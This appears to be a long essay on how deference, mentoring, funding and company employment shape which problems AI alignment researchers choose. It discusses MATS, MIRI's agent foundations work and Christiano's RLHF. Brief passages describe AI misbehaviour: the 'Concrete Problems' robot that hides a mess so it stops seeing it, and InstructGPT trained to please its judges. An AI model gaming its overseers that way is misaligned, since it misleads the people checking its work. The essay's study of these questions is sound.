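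His method may lead him to give the technical problems too little weight. He holds that a side's technical superiority results from winning a scientific controversy, so it can't explain why that side won. Anyone who rejects that premise will put more weight on the training problem, which a leader of the Stanford Research Institute group called the most critical problem. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Navy office, thought building a large machine then would have been pointless anyway.

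Olazaran's work suggests that researchers treated a proof about one kind of network as if it applied to all of them, and that this became hard to reverse once the rival approach had the funding and the jobs. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, pointed out in a 1970 review that the potential of more complex perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but he changed few minds. Olazaran's work gives little support to the broader claim that two famous critics killed a healthy field.

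A few people kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, including Geoffrey Hinton and Teuvo Kohonen in Europe and Stephen Grossberg in the United States. Olazaran notes that most of them were far from the main centres of AI, and that Europe had a larger share of the work than before. The approach probably survived partly because these researchers had different colleagues and different reasons for their interest, often from psychology or the study of the brain.

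### Saying whose opinion it is

Benson-Tilsen's simplest remedy is for people to say when they are deferring and to whom. If Ruth says "I think deception is the most important problem, mainly because Varga thinks so", her listeners won't count her as a second expert. They can ask Varga whether he really believes it, and if they disagree they can argue with him. The 2022 post on timelines gives similar examples, including one where the speaker admits to having no independent view and not knowing whom to trust.

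*Tools for deferring gracefully* adds that people can say what would make them stop trusting the person they follow, such as a run of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong. They can also separate what they saw themselves from what they heard, and look for a weaker claim that they can defend and that still supports their decision. For example, Ruth may have no idea when AGI will arrive, but she might be able to show that her project would be useful for any likely arrival date.

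One reply to the whole case against deference is that people keep most of the benefit if they say openly that they are deferring. Ruth still saves the eighteen months she would have spent studying Varga's assumptions, and her colleagues can discount her opinion accordingly. Benson-Tilsen largely accepts this. He wrote that people could have avoided the correlated failure over Yudkowsky by saying that they were deferring, without having to stop.

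The reply is convincing about double counting. Labelling deference also makes it easier to find out what a leader really believes. It does much less to reduce crowding, because two hundred people who openly follow Varga are still working on Varga's problem. The label might encourage some of them to look elsewhere by showing how few people have checked his reasons. But it also repeats his name, which could make him more famous and bring him more followers.

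People can't label deference they haven't noticed. Benson-Tilsen suggests warning signs, such as being unable to recall the arguments for a belief or feeling nervous about saying the opposite. He has mentored many newcomers and watched them go round workshops asking established researchers what was important and what they should work on. He says he never worked out how to make them see that they were copying a consensus.

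### Refine

A more direct remedy for crowding is to bring in people who start with different ideas. Adam Shimi tried this in 2022 with Refine, an incubator for new alignment researchers at Conjecture, an AI company. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) argued that conceptual research on alignment needed far more approaches. Newcomers found the field hard to enter, and the mentoring and feedback available centred on a few existing research directions. Refine therefore offered a little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' own ideas.

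The first cohort ran from August to October 2022. Posts on the Alignment Forum's *Refine* page show some of the range of its work. Paul Bricman wrote about tying a model's internal representations to human ones, and about ways to compare alignment proposals across risk scenarios. A participant who posted as zeshen considered treating AI safety as an ordinary problem of engineering safety. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel published a set of short ideas and a list of posts he would never write.

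Outsiders don't necessarily bring useful new ideas. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen warns that newcomers who want to question assumptions often pick the easiest one, such as what "alignment" means, and so avoid learning what earlier researchers found. He wants them to study that work closely while continuing to doubt its conclusions. He also advises mentors not to tell people whom to defer to on a key question, because they are likely to learn that they should defer to somebody.

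In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, a post-mortem published a few weeks after the cohort finished, Shimi announced that no further cohorts were planned. The programme would have needed more effort to fully pursue its goal, and he thought that SERI MATS, as MATS was then called, was already doing a great job of expanding conceptual research and seemed open to adopting some of Refine's ideas. One short cohort is far too little to show whether recruiting outsiders produces better approaches, and Shimi's reasons for stopping don't show that it fails. But MATS relied on established mentors, so unless it changed a good deal, it was likely to steer many outsiders towards directions those mentors already favoured.

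## The case that money, jobs and mentors matter more than belief

Refine gave a few newcomers time to work on their own ideas, but most can only do work that someone will fund and supervise, on models they can access. On the third view, much of what looks like deference in the field is a response to these limits. If salaries and supervision moved to another problem, people would move with them, even if no leader had changed their mind.

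### Getting a mentor

MATS is probably the largest supplier of mentors to newcomers. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026), its co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, said that 446 people had been through the programme and that 80% of them had gone on to permanent work in AI safety, some of it funded by grants. Fellows work full time with a mentor for 10 to 12 weeks, and many stay on for another six months or more. In autumn 2026 MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel.

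Mentors at MATS run "streams", each with its own research agenda. MATS's *Summer 2025* compares applying to a stream with applying to PhD supervisors. About one in eighteen applicants for Summer 2026 got an offer (about 120 of 2,200), according to MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's selection data. A language model screened and scored the applications. Applicants who got through then applied to particular streams and could rank them, and the streams ranked the applicants.

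According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 40 of the 108 people who accepted a place joined their first-choice stream, and 26 joined their second or third choice. The other 42 joined a stream they had ranked lower or hadn't ranked at all, often because they had submitted no list. These figures count against a crude version of the third view, in which newcomers take whatever they are given. But applicants could only choose among the streams on offer, and the figures leave out everyone who was turned away.

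Many applicants also seem to have been flexible about the subject. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the summer's experimental streams by area, except for Neel Nanda's, which selects its own fellows.

| Area | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 |
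| Security | 2 | 142 | 71 |

Only 1,059 people reached this stage across the whole programme, so many must have applied in two or more areas, though one team counts under both interpretability and control, which inflates the overlap somewhat. The three large areas attracted similar numbers of applicants, but control and oversight had far more streams than interpretability. Someone open to either was more likely to find a stream in control. Streams differ in size, though, so the table doesn't give the number of places in each area.

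Kidd said the cohort running in January 2026 was about 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency (which includes agent foundations), 10% governance and 9% security. He called this a pretty even mix, but a newcomer who wanted to work on the theory of agents had fewer than half as many openings as one who wanted to test models.

How much say fellows have over their project depends on the stream. In MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellow. A mentor in AI control proposes several projects but will listen to other ideas. The largest group of mentors starts with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows can pitch too. Fellows then get about a week to try out projects before stating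 their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. People from this stream often end up working at these organisations, so a choice made in that week can influence several years of work.

None of this shows what the fellows would have worked on without MATS. The waiting list might help to answer that, since about 63 people just missed a place in Summer 2026 and there is probably a lot of luck in who gets in. In three earlier cohorts, the information in people's applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in how mentors later rated them. Someone could check, two years on, whether the people who just got in were still working on their mentors' topics while the people who just missed were working on a wider range of topics. If so, the place itself probably made the difference, though it could have done so by changing what the fellows believed, since they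 spend months listening to a mentor.

### Who chooses the mentors

Mentors have to compete for places as well. For Winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, and MATS expected to accept 80. According to *MATS Mentor Selection*, by Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited about 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers, who came from nonprofits, think tanks, grantmakers and the safety teams of AI companies, scored the would-be mentors out of ten. MATS generally accepted anyone with 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Interpretability researchers made up a smaller share of the accepted mentors than of the applicants, while those who worked on evaluations or on oversight and control made up a larger share.

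Filan and Kidd call this a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS had "deferred to the local expert" at every stage. When he first chose mentors, in 2022, he did it much less formally, picking people whose writing had influenced him or who happened to be around the offices where he worked. When the programme got funding for 60 fellows, he began to worry that this was an arbitrary way to decide the future of AI safety, because a young field's early directions can have lasting effects. For a more recent summer programme, 275 people applied to be mentors, 30 advisers reviewed them, and MATS rejected about 80%.

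Kidd modelled the committee on the experts whom Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) consulted about its own grants. The podcast's host suspected that MATS was choosing mentors to please its funder. Kidd denied this, saying that the foundation had discussed research directions with MATS much more in the early days, but that for at least two and a half years it had trusted the MATS process and MATS had not consulted it on mentors.

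Even if Kidd is right, the money and places that steer newcomers depend on other people's deference. Suppose an adviser who thinks highly of AI control rates a mentor in that field 8 out of 10, and the mentor gets three fellows, including Ruth. She has never met the adviser and may have no opinion about control, but she is now working on it because of what the adviser believes. The third view is right about Ruth, but better arguments could still change what newcomers work on if they persuaded the 30 advisers rather than the 2,200 applicants.

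Governance research seems to be a case where the availability of mentors matters. Kidd said on The Cognitive Revolution that the MATS committee has historically given governance researchers relatively low ratings, although many of its members work on governance themselves. Governance's share of MATS has stayed about the same for two years. Kidd attributes this to governance research being harder to do well and to other programmes specialising in it. He also suspects the committee is somewhat biased, which is one reason MATS adds mentors for variety. A newcomer who can't find a governance mentor there will experience these judgements as a shortage of places.

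### Grants

Researchers outside universities and companies usually need a donor. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have limited interest in funding alignment research, so most organisations in the field turn to philanthropists, many of them close to effective altruism. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, gave more than $205 million between January 2024 and late 2025 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI".

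We can't work out from that sum what share of the field's money comes from one place, but Kidd gave a rough idea. He told Into AI Safety that funders such as Longview Philanthropy try to fill the gaps Coefficient Giving leaves, but find it very hard to identify anything worth funding that it hasn't already funded. Kidd runs an organisation that Coefficient Giving supports, so he may have a generous view of its judgement. In the same interview he said that many things that should get funding don't, partly because people don't know how to reach the advisers funders listen to. So a newcomer with an unusual idea may fail to get a grant even when there is plenty of money.

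Funders also publish lists of what they would like to support. In its request for proposals on technical AI safety, Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 research areas, marking its favourites with a star and those where it would set a high bar with a dagger. The areas with daggers included more transparent model architectures, conceptual clarity about the risks from powerful AI, and "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence". Ruth's fifteen-year theory of how AI systems acquire goals would probably have earned a dagger. She could have applied anyway, but with only a few months' savings, she would have been wiser to propose work in a starred area.

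The list is good evidence of what the foundation wanted, but much weaker evidence that the list changed anyone's topic. Some starred areas may have been popular before it came out, in which case the foundation was partly following researchers. Measuring the list's influence would require knowing what applicants had planned before they read it, or comparing the topics of people who did and didn't depend on the money.

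### Working inside a company

Companies offer the best pay and, many researchers believe, the best models to study. According to Transformer, the average computer science PhD stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they must work in industry if they want to study state-of-the-art models. Access varies a lot within companies, and some employees report having little more than academics do. But the belief that only insiders do relevant work could draw people into companies even where it is wrong.

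In January 2026, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. If both kept that up for two years, Anthropic's team would be nine times its original size and FAR AI four times. The share of newcomers working on problems that interest Anthropic would then rise even if no one had become more convinced by Anthropic's arguments.

Researchers at AI companies may need permission to publish. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. The former employee said that this affected which projects people would take on, because nobody wants to spend months on something they expect never to publish.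 So review can influence what gets studied even if it blocks no papers. A researcher deciding between measuring how often her company's chatbot misleads customers and making a test model more honest might well choose the second, and never submit anything the lawyers would dislike.

This is one anonymous person's account of one company. Jacob Hilton, who was at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now.

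Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for signs of commercial pressure in what AI companies publish. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, published by five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They then searched the titles and abstracts for topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, and legal liability. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these topics, even though lawsuits had already shown that some of the risks were real. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the low share.

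However, the universities' figure was only 6%, even though they have no product to protect. Strauss and colleagues suggest this may be because outsiders can't see how customers use the models. Only the companies have the conversation logs and incident reports, and when they share data with academics, they often require approval before publication. If that explains the universities' low figure, both groups neglected the subject because of their circumstances, though those circumstances differed. But the small gap between the groups would also make sense if most researchers in both thought other problems mattered more.

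### Do students take after their advisors?

Much larger datasets exist for science as a whole. In *The Longevity of Innovation*, Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026) counted the fields $F$ that a scientist had entered after $N$ papers and fitted the curve $F \sim N^{\beta}$. A high $\beta$ means the scientist keeps moving into new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked on psychology, economics and computer science, had a $\beta$ of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers came with about 65% more fields. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a $\beta$ of 0.23, or about 17% more fields per doubling.

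Lin and colleagues compared this number for 87,840 scientists with that of their main advisors, and found that scientists tended to resemble their advisors. The resemblance was weaker for students who came later in an advisor's career and for those with a wider gap in career age from their advisor. Lin and colleagues conclude that advisors pass on their style of research, and that this influence fades as advisors get older.

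Students aren't assigned to advisors at random, so some of the resemblance could have been there from the start. A student who likes to move between subjects will probably look for a professor who does the same, and the professor may prefer such students. Lin and colleagues also found this kind of matching among collaborators, where wide-ranging scientists tended to work with each other. Selection could explain why the resemblance fades, too. A young professor may attract only students who share her approach, while a famous one also attracts people who want a reference from her. Students and advisors also usually share a discipline, and some disciplines may make it easier to move between subjects.

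The study also measures how widely researchers range across topics, not which problems they choose, and two narrow specialists can work on completely different things. The results make it plausible that supervision has a lasting influence on researchers, but they can't show whether Ruth would still be studying deception ten years after leaving Varga. They also can't separate the effect of an advisor's opinions from that of the advisor's laboratory and grants.

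### What researchers say about deferring

In October 2022, Sam Clarke and a colleague asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong to name the three sources they deferred to most on when powerful AI would arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports the 91 replies. The two most common answers were the respondents' own independent impressions and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known forecast while working at Open Philanthropy. Each came up at least twice as often as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone below them. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

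Clarke also grouped these people, because some of their views rest on similar assumptions. He put Cotra, her forecast, Karnofsky and Christiano in a cluster he labelled "Open Philanthropy", though he said he meant little by the name. The other clusters were Yudkowsky and MIRI, Kokotajlo, respondents' own views, and everyone else. But Cotra and Karnofsky, two of the people whose forecasts respondents trusted most, did both work for Open Philanthropy, the field's best-known funder. If a respondent had chosen a project to suit Cotra's forecast, it would be hard to tell whether her arguments or her employer's money had influenced the choice more.

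Anyone could answer the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of forum users. One reader suspected that people with their own views were keener to reply because having them is "cool". Another said that even anonymous respondents may not like admitting to themselves that they have no inside view, and suggested that the results describe whom people claim to defer to. Some who named a less famous source may also have been relying indirectly on Cotra or Yudkowsky. These problems would make the survey understate deference. The survey also asked about a belief, so it does not show how respondents chose their work.

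McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, reports on 17 longer interviews he conducted for FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. When he asked about the field's mistakes, four people said that too many researchers don't think for themselves. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship", and Ole Jorgensen thought that many people were probably deferring without realising it. Eight thought the field too insular. Three, almost as many as complained about deference, said that it was too close to the big AI companies, whose staff may have an interest in their employer's success and may be contractually limited in what they can say about it. Holly Elmore suggested a different motive, that people persuade themselves that the work they already enjoy is the best way to save the world.

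McLean interviewed only seventeen people, too few for the difference between three and four to mean anything, and he didn't ask all of them about every topic. He chose them partly for their seniority and the diversity of their opinions. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several interviewees criticised it. The interviewees were also describing other people's mistakes, which people acknowledge more readily than their own.

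More recently, Simon Lermen, a former fellow in two MATS cohorts, recalled in *Simon Lermen's Shortform* that people strongly motivated by the risk of extinction were the exception in both. He saw some truth in another critic's remark that half the fellows couldn't really explain, by the end, why AI might be an existential risk. If so, those fellows had hardly been deferring to anyone about the importance of the problem. They could have come for the training, the career or the interest of the work. This is one participant's impression, but it is what one would expect if the third view were right.

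A better survey would ask researchers how they came to their current problem, what else they could have worked on at the time, and whether they would switch to another problem if it came with the same salary, mentor and models. Researchers might still flatter themselves, but their answers about offers they had would be easier to check than answers about whom they trust.

### When a leader tells people to resign

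Prominent people and good jobs usually pull newcomers in the same direction, so it is hard to tell which matters more. The two conflicted in October 2026, when Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier AI companies. Staff who deferred to him had a reason to resign, even though staying would let them keep their salaries and their access to models.

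It is hard to tell who has acted on the call. The most useful evidence would come from employees who say they agree with Bengio. If most of them stay, pay or access is probably outweighing belief, unless they think they can do more good from inside. Headcounts would be a poor guide, because a team that triples every year can lose a tenth of its members without the loss showing. Resignations alone wouldn't settle it either, since people also leave because of doubts they already had.

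Those who stay because they disagree with Bengio may be deferring to someone else, such as Dario Amodei or Chris Olah, who also have large reputations and work at one of the companies in question. Others may agree with Bengio but have nowhere else to work. His nonprofit, LawZero, was among the groups that took fellows through MATS in Summer 2026, as was Anthropic's alignment science team. But even an employee who trusted Bengio completely could move only if LawZero or a similar organization had a vacancy.

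## How decision theory and learning from human feedback gained and lost researchers

It is too early to know how many people will take Bengio's advice, but alignment researchers have changed direction before. Yudkowsky drew people into *agent foundations*, mathematical research on idealised agents, which his institute later largely gave up. Christiano argued for working on ordinary machine learning systems, and his circle developed RLHF, which AI companies now use in their products. Several participants have explained why they joined or left, though mostly years later, when they knew the outcome.

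### Why decision theory seemed relevant

According to MIRI (2024), the institute worked for most of its history on how to build AI systems far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe. Such a system might be able to copy and rewrite itself, and standard theories of rational choice imply that agents with these abilities should act in odd ways.

Suppose an AI plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause. The AI can't affect what its copy does, and defecting earns more points either way, so it defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 point. If the AI had foreseen the game before it was copied, it would have done better to rewrite itself so that both versions would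 cooperate, and it would have chosen to do so under causal decision theory.

An agent is *reflectively stable* if it would keep its way of making decisions when given the chance to change it. The AI in the example isn't, so someone who had studied only its original design would wrongly predict its later behaviour. The same could happen with an AI's goals. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen gave a version of this argument in which people could learn from decision theory which agents are possible and which are stable, and so what they could adjust to set an AI's values.

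Nobody had an AI system on which to test this. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a critical history by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, describes Nate Soares's 2015 account of the approach at MIRI, where researchers asked what they would still be unable to solve if the problem were far simpler. In a 2018 post, a character who spoke for Yudkowsky repeatedly warned against looking for direct links between this research and its applications. That may be a sensible attitude to basic research, but it left newcomers to judge the programme mostly by the arguments and the reputations of the people making them.

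### Why people joined

Benson-Tilsen admits that he worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. He also had a respectable argument for working on it, the longer one about stable agents, which he still considers true and useful.

His is only one case. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers say Yudkowsky's writings, including his *Harry Potter* fan fiction, helped them decide to work on alignment, but deciding to join the field is different from choosing to work on decision theory. Some contributors clearly had views of their own. Christiano wrote several agent foundations papers before he argued for a different approach. Wei Dai invented updateless decision theory, one of the programme's central ideas, while disagreeing with Yudkowsky about strategy.

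Benson-Tilsen thinks deference led the field to neglect persuading people not to build AGI. Dai instead blames errors by Yudkowsky that people should have spotted for themselves, and that Dai had argued against in posts and comments at the time. One error was overestimating how fast research would go, even on narrow problems that Yudkowsky worked on himself. Dai noted that decision theory was still far from solved about sixteen years later. He also thought Yudkowsky bore much of the responsibility for the deference, because Yudkowsky wrote so confidently and didn't explicitly discourage it.

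Benson-Tilsen agreed that people had deferred too much, and said he had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. But he wanted Dai to compare what happened with a world in which nobody had written Yudkowsky's essays, not with a better version of Yudkowsky. Another commenter wasn't sure that world would be worse, since the essays had drawn many young people into AI. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted that in 2006 or 2010.

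Dai's point about the pace of research has held up best, because MIRI later reached a similar conclusion about its own work. His other criticisms are harder to judge because they depend on what would have happened under a different strategy. Newcomers in 2016 could read Dai, an accomplished decision theorist, disagreeing with Yudkowsky about strategy, so if they followed Yudkowsky anyway, it wasn't because there was no informed critic. They may never have come across Dai's comments, or may have found them unconvincing.

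### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and moved towards public awareness and governance research in 2023. In January 2024 it announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. MIRI said it made this change because alignment research, its own and other people's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the institute had become relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

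A shortage of money doesn't explain the change. MIRI had received major donations in 2020 and 2021 and was spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year. It expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It didn't know whether the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund communications and policy work. Its leaders took a financial risk by changing course, which makes their stated reason easier to believe.

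We know less about what MIRI's researchers thought. A reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether staff who might have been recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could move to policy and outreach. Someone who had followed Yudkowsky into decision theory might have left because Yudkowsky had lost hope in it, because their job had ended, or because their own results were disappointing. We couldn't tell which from a list of departures.

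In 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team said in reply to a forum post by Roko that the institute still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

### Who still works on agent foundations

Ngo has moved towards agent foundations while MIRI has moved away from it. He began with very different research and says his opinion of the field has kept improving. He thinks Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and a few others are making very important progress, and he wants agent foundations to be his main focus for the next year. He also has a group of MATS fellows, so some newcomers are again learning the subject from a well-known advocate.

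Researchers have also started to apply decision theory to current models. A commenter on Ngo's post listed several examples. In one experiment, the Chinese model Kimi favoured causal decision theory more after reinforcement learning on games against a twin, similar to the game above.

Money has been a problem for some of this work. Jan Kulveit belongs to ACS, a group in Prague that studies how agents can be composed of other agents. He recalls that in early 2023 its members saw several easy ways to make language models more capable, but neither published nor pursued them, and carried on with theory. Kulveit thinks they could have become richer and more famous if they had used these ideas. ACS had trouble keeping people and raising money until its funding improved in 2026. Kulveit has a stake in this account, and groups can struggle for many reasons, but it suggests that a research programme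 can lose researchers who still believe in it.

Several commenters also argued about prestige. One complained that nobody offers Garrabrant podcast appearances, while people who have worked at AI companies get plenty of attention. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, answered that in his circles Garrabrant is very well respected and having worked at an AI company, especially on capabilities, badly hurts a person's reputation. Others pointed out that Garrabrant's work is very technical and that Yudkowsky is famous without having worked at an AI company. Both sides may be describing their own circles accurately, in which case a newcomer's idea of which work is prestigious would depend on whom they met first.

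### Christiano's alternative

In 2016 Amodei, Olah, Christiano, John Schulman and two others published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which gave machine learning researchers problems they could start studying straight away on small, existing systems. The running example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going round would take longer, or cover up a mess so that it no longer sees one. Its owner has time to check only a little of its work. It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new methods, or behave badly in a building unlike the one where it was trained.

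Christiano argued in the same year for working on "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built with roughly existing methods and no fundamentally new discoveries about intelligence. According to Ngo, he was answering people who thought nobody could do useful work until they knew more about what powerful AI would look like, and others, particularly at MIRI, who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano's position gave researchers a reason to start at once, because they already had simple versions of the systems they might need to align.

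The evidence was suggestive but limited. Deep learning had produced impressive results, but people only slowly came to believe that it would keep improving as systems grew. Amodei set out that belief around 2018 in a document he never released. In 2019 Jan Leike gave a talk at DeepMind predicting AGI in about six years, and Ngo remembers almost nobody there agreeing except Shane Legg, a co-founder. Progress was faster than most people expected but slower than Amodei and Leike expected.

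A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), who had followed the field since about 2010, remembered Yudkowsky and Christiano as its two main thought leaders for much of that time. As he recalled, Yudkowsky thought alignment was so hard that it needed agent foundations, while Christiano thought there was a reasonable chance of aligning prosaic AI. Newcomers could end up working on very different problems depending on which man they deferred to.

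### From amplification to RLHF

Christiano's best-known proposal was iterated amplification, a way to train AI systems on tasks too large for a person to check. Suppose a person can read ten pages of a contract and list the risks, and a model has learned to imitate this. To assess a 300-page contract, the person gives ten pages to each of 30 copies of the model, reads their lists and writes an overall assessment. Developers then train a new model to produce such assessments by itself. In the next step, the person gives 300 pages to each of 30 copies of the new model, and can assess 9,000 pages.

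The hope was that if imitating a person is safe, combining many imitators will be safe too. Yudkowsky objected that this hides the hard part in the interactions between the imitators, and Ngo broadly agrees. In the contract, for example, a definition on page 240 might turn a harmless-looking clause on page 12 into a trap, and no imitator would have read both pages.

RLHF is simpler. People compare two outputs, A and B, and developers train a second model to give each output a score, $r$, that predicts their choices:

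$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers then train the original model to produce high-scoring outputs. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues used roughly this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human comparisons. Researchers later applied the method to language models, which led to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

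Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Geoffrey Irving had proposed having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Irving, Christiano and Leike justified RLHF as a first step towards methods for supervising systems that people can't easily check. Ngo thinks these later methods mostly never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, neither of which got far, while Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI systems. RLHF became a standard way to make chatbots useful, so companies had a commercial reason to hire people for it regardless of anyone's views on alignment.

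### Ngo's account of Christiano's influence

Christiano was known for careful thinking, and several of his predictions came true. Ngo thinks that because Christiano worked at OpenAI, people counted this reputation and record in favour of the company's research directions and overall strategy, as well as his own research. At the time, Amodei was pushing OpenAI to build much larger language models, partly on the grounds that alignment researchers needed a model that could discuss human values. Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, but Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there, only an endorsement of its safety team.

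If this is right, people were deferring to an opinion that they had inferred from Christiano's choice of employer and that he didn't hold. But Ngo names nobody who joined or supported OpenAI for this reason. He reports what Christiano told him, while his claim about what the community concluded is an inference from having been part of it.

Christiano's silence after he left is also hard to interpret. In the comments on his 2026 statement, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement. Another commenter said the agreement included a promise not to disparage the company, and Christiano disputed that commenter's source on its legal and practical effects. This time he wrote that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Ngo took the appointment as a commitment not to speak honestly about the company. Another commenter doubted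 that Christiano still had much influence, since he had largely stopped commenting after joining the US government. A third said they often wondered what Christiano thought about new developments and didn't know whose posts to read instead.

Ngo also blames the way Christiano framed the choice. Ngo thinks both Christiano and MIRI treated a deeper understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AI from scratch. That left out the option Ngo now favours, which is using agent foundations to align neural networks that other people were building anyway. The term "prosaic AI alignment" may have made this worse, because it can mean either aligning prosaic AI or aligning AI by prosaic methods. Ngo only guesses that Christiano overlooked this option, but newcomers who learned their options from the two leaders could easily have missed it.

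Ngo says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI in 2021. He also recalls Schulman presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the web, as an alignment project because looking things up might make models more honest. That argument was apparently enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton. But a commenter who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team remembered arguing at the time that this was obviously a poor justification, and had worked on something else.

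Ngo's account isn't reliable on every point. He wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. Commenters replied that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it. Ngo withdrew the claim, explaining that he had no inside information and had inferred it from Amodei's role as the paper's senior author.

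### The replies

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems that people can't easily check, defended RLHF as a scientific first step. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate between AI systems and it had seemed to work, they would have needed RLHF as a baseline to tell whether the debate had helped or the model had simply benefited from human labels. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano in his position. He isn't neutral, because he works on the kind of research Ngo criticises, but anyone can assess his argument without trusting Christiano.

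One commenter recalled that Yudkowsky had liked the RLHF paper, and another corrected this to a later paper on training models to summarise text. Yudkowsky was pleased that the researchers realised their method would break down if pushed too far, and measured how far. Ngo called this surprising, and said it moved him a little towards thinking that RLHF had been a reasonable bet that turned out badly. Yudkowsky's approval also weakens the idea that only Christiano's admirers saw merit in the research.

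Christiano defended his work in a retrospective that Ngo quotes. He thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good dialogue instead of using RLHF. Ngo replies that people preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model more than a hundred times larger, which he says had been trained on examples. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, suggested that this result was inflated because InstructGPT had been trained to please the people judging it. Ngo first thought this made little difference, but conceded in the comments that it might greatly reduce the hundredfold figure. He still finds it suspicious that Christiano's original retrospective didn't mention ChatGPT.

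Christiano's other defence is that avoiding RLHF would have slowed progress at first and made it more abrupt later. If people learn late how much a model can do, they may already have the chips to improve it very quickly. Ngo considers this a rationalisation, because earlier progress also gives people more time to build on it. A commenter thought Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which is about how long the world spends with nearly dangerous systems. The world might spend three years at that stage if it got there in 2026 with few chips, but only one if it got there in 2030 with many. Whether this happens depends on how much early progress itself speeds up chip production, which neither Ngo nor the commenter could settle.

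Two commenters also explained people's choices without relying much on bad faith. One thought junior researchers copy whatever the most respected person is doing without understanding that person's reasons. For example, he thought many newcomers to AI control largely wasted their time, because Redwood Research had taken up the subject for reasons specific to its own situation. Kulveit thought salaries and status gradually change what people believe, until they sincerely think the well-paid job is helpful. If he is right, asking researchers whether belief or money moved them won't separate the two, because the money will have influenced the belief.

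Money and prestige explain the departures from OpenAI less well. A commenter pointed out that Christiano and Hilton both left to work at the Alignment Research Center, a small organisation that does theoretical research. Ngo answered that a few years at a leading company may give someone most of the status it can offer. That could be true, but if his explanation fits both staying and leaving, neither is much evidence for it.

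### Would deep learning have moved people anyway?

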